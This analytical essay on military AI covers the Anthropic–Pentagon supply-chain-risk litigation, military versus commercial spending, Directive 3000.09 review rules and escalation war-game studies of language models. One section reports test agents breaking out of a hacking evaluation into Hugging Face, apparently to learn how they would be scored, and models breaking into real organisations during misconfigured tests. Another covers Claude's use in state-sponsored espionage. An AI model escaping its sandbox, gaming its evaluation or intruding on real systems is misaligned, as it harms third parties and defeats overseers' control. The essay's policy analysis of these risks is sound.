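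The 2018 act, known as FASCSA, has a broader definition. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it applies to "any person" who might sabotage a product, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The decision depended on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's statement that the court had "no reason to doubt" that the company acted "with noble intentions".

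The majority also thought the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and the argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what the model would do. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

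The two courts described Anthropic's power over its model differently. Judge Lin treated the usage policy as a promise that the company could not enforce by technical means, while Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both descriptions can be accurate at different times, because Anthropic cannot alter a model already running on a military network but decides how to train the next one. Pentagon staff and cloud companies test each new model before they approve it, which should catch an obvious refusal. If the Pentagon replaces its models as often as Hegseth wants, however, they will have to run these tests frequently and quickly.

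Claude's refusals are weaker evidence than they seem. Those in Judge Lin's record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the statute in her case, so the rulings are compatible on that point. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because Judge Lin concluded that the government would not have imposed these penalties if Anthropic had refused in private, while the appeals court concluded that the refusal itself was the reason.

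The meaning of "manipulate" may be the part of the appeals court's decision that matters most to AI developers. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, a defence secretary who reasonably judges that such training puts military systems at risk can exclude the developer, even if it acted openly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage.

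In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over its lawful use. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not by itself explain why companies whose military work doesn't involve Claude should have to stop dealing with Anthropic, as Hegseth first demanded.

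On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request a week later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

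On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

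### Obedient models and malevolent ones

The Pentagon pressed developers hard for fewer restrictions and punished the one that refused. That is different from asking for a malevolent system in Yampolskiy's sense, and the published documents contain no request for an AI that is hostile to people in general or that its owner cannot stop. Michael and the appeals court feared a model that would disobey instructions, which is what the argument from control predicts a military customer will fear.

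However, Hegseth's memorandum and the draft clause are about models that carry out requests, and neither requires a model that stops on command. Soldiers need models that do both, and so does anyone worried about losing control of AI. A model that hardly ever refuses would also suit a would-be dictator. This is a danger even if the Pentagon has no plan to use it that way, because a later government would inherit the models and the contracts.

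The record gives more support to people who worry about haste, because Hegseth openly ordered the department to accept more risk in order to move faster. He gave reasons that his own side would find patriotic.

Unreleased government documents could still change this account. Hegseth's memorandum refers to a classified annex with further projects, and most of the contract papers are redacted. The redacted section on mission models in OpenAI's February contract would be especially useful. If it lists unlawful requests that a military model must still refuse, the Pentagon was probably trying to get rid of refusals that hinder ordinary soldiers. If it only sets a low refusal rate, OpenAI has agreed to build a model whose main safeguard is the good faith of the people who give it orders.

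## Is military demand large enough to steer AI development?

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI developers were worth at most $200 million each. Anthropic said its agreement would last two years, so it could earn an average of $100 million a year if the Pentagon spent the full amount. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached about $65 billion, so the agreement could supply about 0.15 per cent of it. A customer that provides such a small share of a company's revenue cannot normally decide what the company builds.

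The table compares the same $100 million with other revenue figures. It assumes that OpenAI's agreement would also pay out over two years.

| Revenue figure | Amount a year | Share from $100 million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2025, times four | $5.6 billion | 1.8% | Company filing |
| Anthropic, run rate in July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.15% | Press report |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, times four | $68 billion | 0.15% | Company filing |
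| Anthropic, run rate in October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% | Company filing |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026, times four | $40 billion | 0.25% | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate in November 2026 | $50 billion | 0.20% | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic's latest figures are the most reliable because they come from the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, and investors can sue over false statements in such a filing. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* summarises the filing. The run rate is still a projection, which the company calculates by scaling up 28 days of usage fees and one month of subscriptions to a full year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*.

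OpenAI's figures are much less certain. In September, The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) put the company's run rate at nearly $70 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* gives $50 billion for the end of November and says the figure had hardly changed in two months, so the two reports cannot both be right. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* adds that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Even on the lowest estimate, the contract would make up a quarter of 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

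Anthropic also reports that contracts with all government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That could still be a large sum, because the company earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 1 per cent of that is $330 million, more than the whole Pentagon ceiling. The figure may also leave out money that reaches Anthropic through contractors and cloud companies. Public records are little help, because the only Anthropic contract that Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, found in the federal spending database was a State Department award of $18,960.

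### Influence beyond the contract

The government can also put pressure on a developer through its other customers, as the ban on Anthropic showed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, regardless of how the lawsuits end (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer in response, and the government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. The power to impose these restrictions comes from export law, so the government would have it even if the armed forces bought no AI.

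So far the pressure has not stopped Anthropic from growing. Harris and Cho report that its revenue run rate rose from $14 billion two weeks before the February 2026 ban to more than $47 billion in May. The day after the ban, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, while some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. A developer that sells mainly to the public and to businesses may lose more customers than it gains by pleasing the military.

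Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause. A small contract can change a product when the change is cheap. Suppose training and testing a special version of a finished model costs $10 million (an invented figure). A contract worth $100 million a year would pay for this ten times over. The same contract could hardly change how a developer pre-trains its next general model, because it is small compared with what developers spend on computing. Anthropic alone spent about $14 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026.

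xAI may be easier to influence than its contract suggests. It now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which told investors that good relations with government agencies are critical to its business.

### Do armed forces fund most AI researchers?

Yampolskiy claimed in 2015 that militaries paid for most AI researchers. That would have been close to the truth in the 1960s for the leading American laboratories, which depended heavily on ARPA (now DARPA). *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) says the Pentagon was arguably the first major investor in AI and remains a major one, though companies now lead.

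The paper gives a figure of $1.8 billion for the Pentagon's AI research, development, testing and evaluation. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, which is a guess, that would pay for 6,000 researchers, but much of the money goes on testing and equipment instead. The largest AI conferences draw more than 6,000 people, and Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter was $5 billion. The premise may have been true in 2015, but it is almost certainly false now.

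In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted 45 projects in 30 countries that were trying to build AGI. Few had military connections, and those were mostly American university groups with grants from military research offices. The institute's 2020 update counted 72 projects in 37 countries and again found such connections in only a minority. Both surveys relied on public information, so they would have missed a secret programme. They also counted projects rather than people or money, so a professor with three students counted as much as Google DeepMind.

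Military grants may still influence universities more than their size suggests. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* examines the Pentagon's calls for grant proposals from 2007 to 2023 and describes a recurring "one small problem" caveat, in which the Pentagon praises the progress so far, then names a remaining problem that justifies the next round of funding. The paper argues that even "basic" research grants enlist scientists in a military agenda and make it easier for them not to think of their work as lethal. The calls are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they can't show what the same scientists would have studied with other money.

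Yampolskiy needs this premise to suggest that AI research as a whole follows the wishes of armed forces, but his argument does not depend on it.

### The budget for autonomous systems

The Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for the 2027 fiscal year for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which it set up in 2025. The office received $225.9 million the year before, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so the request was about 240 times as large. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts drones and defences against them at about 5 per cent of a $1.5 trillion request.

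Most of this money would not buy AI. An official told Task & Purpose that the sum covers procurement, maintenance and training for all unmanned systems. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a total of $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying troops under attack | 13.5 |
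| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, which presumably means software that lets machines work together, accounts for 8 per cent. The rest could still increase demand for autonomy, because Hegseth wants to go from thousands of systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, and no army could train a pilot for each. But an earlier programme planned to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or less than $3,000 each, which leaves little room for an expensive onboard computer. The money would probably encourage small, specialised programs that recognise vehicles, and do little for the large general models that most worry people like Soares.

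Congress may not provide most of it. The bulk depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget changes by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). In June, *'A terrible risk': Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026) reported doubts among the senators who draft spending bills. The House then passed a defence policy bill without the $350 billion reconciliation request, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

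MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that in November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, about one-eighteenth of the request but 13 times what the group received the year before. Emil Michael has said that if Congress rejects the full request, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. Military demand is therefore real, but the size of the request is a poor measure of it.

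The administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, again through reconciliation, which could matter more to general AI. That is more than three times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first nine months of 2026. A military that owned that many chips could train a large model itself, without a developer's permission, if it could hire the people. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, so the Pentagon would still not be the dominant buyer.

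### Firms that live on military contracts

Specialised defence firms have much less freedom to turn the Pentagon down. Palantir, which makes software for analysing data, earned about 55 per cent of its 2024 revenue from governments. Anduril builds drones and the software that coordinates them, mainly for armed forces, and press reports put its 2024 revenue at about $1 billion. If Anduril won a tenth of the Senate committee's extra $3 billion, the $300 million would equal about 30 per cent of its 2024 revenue. The same sum would be less than half of 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

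Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find targets with AI, shows how such firms take over work that others decline. Google withdrew after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir soon took its place. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes the main result, the Maven Smart System, which American forces have used for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

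The system's tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Nobody had to design those models for war. A defence firm can connect a general model to military data and show its output to an officer who chooses targets, so the military can get much of what it wants without steering the model's developer.

The Pentagon also depends on companies it does not control. Toh and Mullins contrast this with the Second World War, when government planners set prices and told manufacturers what to produce. The Pentagon now mostly rents its AI. In September 2026, Michael said it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). But Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

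### Chinese and Russian demand

Much of the public evidence on Chinese demand comes from purchasing notices. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That total is inferred from what the military chose to publish, and it is now several years old. It looks similar to the Pentagon's $1.8 billion, though the two figures may not count the same things.

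Reuters reported in 2025 that a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It also described a military vehicle that the state arms maker Norinco said ran on DeepSeek's technology. A tender proves that someone in the military wanted a product, but not that the product works or that DeepSeek designed its models for military use.

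Even less is public about Russia, and nobody outside its government knows how much it spends on autonomous weapons. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself using a small commercial computer from the American company Nvidia. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Western parts in Russian weapons, but a recovered drone is better evidence than an official's speech. The drone suggests that Russia can build autonomous weapons from civilian components without a leading AI industry of its own.

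Uncertainty about foreign programmes adds to American demand. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", including China and Russia, to justify its recommendations. Chinese and Russian officials presumably use American budgets to justify their own spending.

### Misusing ordinary models instead

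A state might not need to commission harmful AI if an ordinary model can do the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Outsiders cannot check the attribution because the company did not publish its evidence.

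If the account is right, commercial customers had paid to develop the tool, and the spies needed only access to it. But Claude sometimes claimed to have found secrets that were public or passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also noticed the campaign and closed the accounts. An army could not rely on a service that a foreign company might cut off during a war.

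Open-weight models solve that problem. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could not enforce them on an open-weight model. Meta replied that a single outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in its own AI. ChatBIT was a research project, and the published account does not show that any unit used it in operations.

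These cases make the objection strong for hacking, propaganda and planning, where a general model already has most of the necessary skill. The objection is weak for a drone, which has to recognise a tank from a moving camera with a small computer and no radio link. No civilian product does exactly that, so somebody has to pay for it. Adapting an open-weight model is also a cheap way to build a deliberately harmful system. Misuse therefore reduces what a state has to commission and how much influence military money has, but it may not reduce the harm.

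Developers also know less about their customers than they would like. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. That is at least five times what it earned from government agencies. Much of this revenue probably came from rival laboratories that used Claude's answers to train their own models, not from spies, but the estimate still shows how much use can break a developer's rules.

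### What military money shapes

Military demand has its greatest influence on weapons autonomy, because armed forces are nearly the only buyers and their suppliers have few other customers. It also shapes special versions of general models, such as Claude Gov, which developers can make at little extra cost.

Offensive cyber tools depend only partly on military demand. Intelligence services pay for programs aimed at particular targets, as they did with Stuxnet, but the general ability to break into computers now grows out of commercial work on programming. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's growth comes largely from software developers who use Claude to write code. A model that understands code well enough to repair it can also find its weaknesses, so this ability would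 have emerged even if militaries had bought nothing.

Military spending does not seem to determine how large the leading models are, how they are pre-trained or when they are released. Those decisions mostly respond to commercial demand. To supply even a tenth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, the Pentagon would have to spend about $6.8 billion a year with the company, or 68 times the most that the 2025 contract allowed. This is evidence against the claim that armed forces drive AI as a whole, but a small firm could still build a dangerous weapon.

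Some missing figures could change this assessment. One is how much the Pentagon has actually paid developers, including through Palantir and cloud companies, compared with the contract ceilings. Another is how much intelligence services spend on offensive AI, which is classified. A third is the share of each developer's engineers and chips used for military versions, which matters because a company could assign 10 per cent of its best researchers to a customer that brings in 0.15 per cent of its revenue.

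## Is military AI checked more or less strictly than civilian AI?

Military money has its greatest influence on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has published detailed rules for checking them. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires the builders of many such weapons to get permission from senior officials twice. A company usually needs no permission to release a chatbot. The military rules therefore look stricter on paper, but whether they are stricter in practice depends on which systems they cover and who does the testing.

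### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive's text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the swarm of 1,000 tank-hunting drones counts as an autonomous weapon. Before it reached a battlefield, it would go through the following steps:

1. The armed service that wants the swarm asks for permission to begin formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to agree. They check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the drones will stop, or ask an operator, if they cannot finish within the intended time and area.
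2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They also look for behaviour that nobody expected.
3. The service asks again before fielding the swarm, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The three officials check the tests, the legal review, the operators' training and the procedure for switching the drones off. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the drones quickly if a fault appears later.
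4. After fielding, the service monitors the swarm and tests changes to its software. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings become substantially different, it needs both approvals again.

These rules work best against a weapon that cannot be stopped. A swarm with solar panels, no time limit and no radio receiver should fail the first step because it could not end its attack. A swarm without a receiver might still pass if it stopped by itself after thirty minutes. If engineers lowered the software's threshold from 95 to 50 per cent, officials would have to judge whether the change was substantial. The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for officials to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

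American policy does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" means a person assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

### Systems outside the senior review

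A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, if it is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. An officer who sends the 1,000 drones against a column he has seen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, but if he sends them to find any armoured vehicle in an area of four square kilometres, he is using an autonomous one.

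According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy. A drone classed as semi-autonomous could therefore be identical to one classed as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without approval, but a written rule is easier to break in a losing battle than a technical limit.

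Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from sudden attack, such as the Phalanx gun, are also exempt from the senior review if they fire at objects, not people. This is reasonable because a crew with ten seconds to stop a missile needs automation and can still switch the gun off.

Other exclusions matter more for frontier models. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or software that is not a weapon. It leaves out a program that breaks into power grids, a camera drone that follows protest leaders home, and possibly a model that recommends targets to an officer. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Horowitz said several other policies governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to the directive. These systems may therefore face other checks,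 but not the directive's two approvals.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the monthly board Hegseth set up to waive requirements could perhaps set it aside too.

It is hard to know how often weapons have gone through the review. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to do so. Perhaps no service had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the exceptions covered everything the services wanted. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

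### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, separately requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require a similar review, and Directive 3000.09 extends it to modifications of autonomous weapons.

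Chatbots undergo nothing quite like the legal review that states give their weapons. But each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish the result. Reviewers also judge whether a weapon is lawful, which is a separate question from whether it is reliable. A lawyer can approve a drone designed to attack only tanks, but he depends on testers to know whether it can distinguish a tank from a bus in the rain.

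### New orders in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No reliable public report confirms an update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains several demands that a safety researcher would welcome. Any AI the national-security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where controllable means that people can monitor and correct the system. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods and a test range for AI. But it directs the same agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum reversed several oversight requirements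 from the Biden years.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter that month what would protect soldiers and allies if a quick revision of the directive shortened testing or weakened human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Legislators could write some of the protections into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate bill that would regulate autonomous weapons and military AI, and a House version that would leave more to the Pentagon, though neither was certain to pass.

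The Pentagon had also revised its manual on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the April version as expecting "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", though it also recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official, describing present practice, replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. The April version is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public version dates from 2018.

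A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September, on weapons that shoot down or jam drones, is a more concrete example of how approval is changing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials may grant temporary approval when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and the services may not repeat another service's safety review unless something important has changed. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force.

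There are good reasons for this, because enemy drones kill soldiers while approvals are pending, and repeating a sound test wastes time. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. But an official with doubts now has to defend a refusal to his superiors, which makes approval the easier choice. If the Pentagon used the same procedure for weapons that hunt people, the official with doubts would matter most.

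### Fewer people to do the checking

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than the weapons' buyers would judge them. Under Directive 3000.09, the office approves test plans for major programmes and decides what data the services collect afterwards.

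In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military officers and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The services still test their own weapons, so halving this office did not halve all testing. But the office was the check most independent of the people who want a weapon to succeed. The reason Hegseth gave for the cut involves much the same trade of precautions for speed as the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority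 to run operational tests. Testing could then become even less independent, because the commander who wanted a weapon could also be in charge of testing it.

The best recent evidence on practice is a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. It covered officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects cannot represent 300, and some were at an early stage, but continuous monitoring is one of the easier commitments to plan for.

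Only 3 of the 10 posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division were filled in February, and officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). Directive 3000.09 tells the officials who approve autonomous weapons to check that the weapons' AI is consistent with this plan, almost half of which is still unfinished.

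Short deadlines make the shortage worse. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a fault to be fairly sure that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000 times. To meet Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new commercial models, they would have to run 100 trials a day. A computer can put 3,000 written questions to a model in an afternoon, but nobody can fly 100 realistic drone attacks a day for a month. Testers would have to rely on simulations, which contain only the situations their designers thought of.

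### What civilian developers have to show

Leading AI companies publish a system card for each important model, describing the tests they ran and the dangers they found. They also let outside evaluators, such as the British government's AI Security Institute and the American non-profit METR, examine some models before release. These checks are largely voluntary. The company chooses most of the tests, decides how much time the evaluators get, and can release the model regardless of what they find.

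The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. However, the Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act's preamble says that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. A program sold for both civilian and military work still falls under the Act, but a separate version made only for an army does not, even if it refuses fewer requests than the civilian version.

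The greatest strength of civilian checking may be that anyone can test a commercial model after release. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment in GPT-4o without needing a security clearance. Outsiders have also studied how commercial models behave in simulated wars.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model governed eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from a list of actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models and three starting scenarios: no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack.

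All five models, which are now obsolete, escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races with one another and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A base version of GPT-4, which had no safety training, was the most violent. Its behavior is a reason for caution about military models with "minimal refusal rates", although a base model also follows instructions badly and may have chosen some of its attacks more or less at random.

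Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose what to announce and what to do. Its action did not have to match its announcement. The options, based on Herman Kahn's 1960s ladder of escalation, ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

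At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, however badly it was losing. The setting also changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known time limit.

Payne's 95 per cent figure does not measure how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war, because the rules put two nuclear powers in a severe crisis and offered them many ways to escalate. A model may also treat such a crisis as fiction, in which nobody dies and surrender would make a less interesting story. The 21 games are not independent pieces of evidence, since the same three models played each other repeatedly. Most importantly, no group of people played by the same rules. The war games that Schneider,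 Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers and officials ended in nuclear attacks much less often, but they used a different scenario.

The change in GPT-5.2's behavior under a deadline is more useful to know than the headline figure. A general who had tested the model only in open-ended exercises could have judged it cautious and then consulted it in a crisis with an ultimatum. To avoid this mistake, he would need to test the same model in the specific job he wants it to do. Directive 3000.09 does not require such a test for software that only advises, because that software is not a weapon.

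### What secrecy hides and protects

Payne could not have repeated his study on the models in the Pentagon's classified networks. Developers also know little about those models, since Anthropic could not see what officers asked Claude Gov. If such a model became more aggressive under a deadline, only its users and a few testers with clearances would be able to notice.

Secrecy makes a military model's weights harder to steal. It also keeps test results from an enemy, who could use them to find, for example, a paint pattern that makes drones mistake a tank for a bus. The openness of commercial models helps attackers as well as researchers, because both can take their time looking for weaknesses.

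An army can let inspectors in and still keep its weaknesses secret. The GAO examined ten military projects and published how many fell short of the department's principles without revealing how an enemy could defeat any of them. Inspectors with clearances could publish failure rates in the same way.

### Commercial agents that broke into real organisations

Civilian checks failed badly in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how the test would score them. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly.

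No military customer had asked for any of this. The developers had trained general models for commercial use and were testing how dangerous they were. The incidents are strong evidence that a dangerous system can arise without military demand, and they count against the idea that malice is the main thing to fear. They also count against the idea that a civilian laboratory is a safe place to examine such a system, because the attacks happened during testing.

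The public could read METR's investigation about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's disclosure took longer, as some of its incidents dated back to April. If agents on a classified network had attacked the wrong target in a test, outsiders might not have learned of it for years. The absence of similar reports about military AI is therefore only weak evidence that military tests are safer.

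### Which side is stricter

The answer differs from one check to another. The table compares the Pentagon's treatment of autonomous weapons with the treatment of leading commercial models.

| Check | Autonomous weapons | Commercial models | Stricter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | Two senior approvals, with exceptions | Usually none | Military |
| Legal review | Required for each weapon | Left mostly to the company | Military |
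| Ability to stop the system | Required | Left mostly to the company | Military, on paper |
| Independent testing | An office with half its former staff | Outside evaluators, by agreement | Unclear |
| Testing by the public | Impossible | Possible after release | Civilian |
| Published results and incidents | Rare | Common, but incomplete | Civilian |
| Protection from theft | Classified networks | Company security | Probably military |

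Directive 3000.09 does not cover military hacking programs or planning software, so the first row does not apply to them. They may go through other strict reviews that the public cannot see. On the available evidence, a general model probably gets less outside scrutiny when it advises officers than when it helps office workers, although its mistakes in the military role could kill people.

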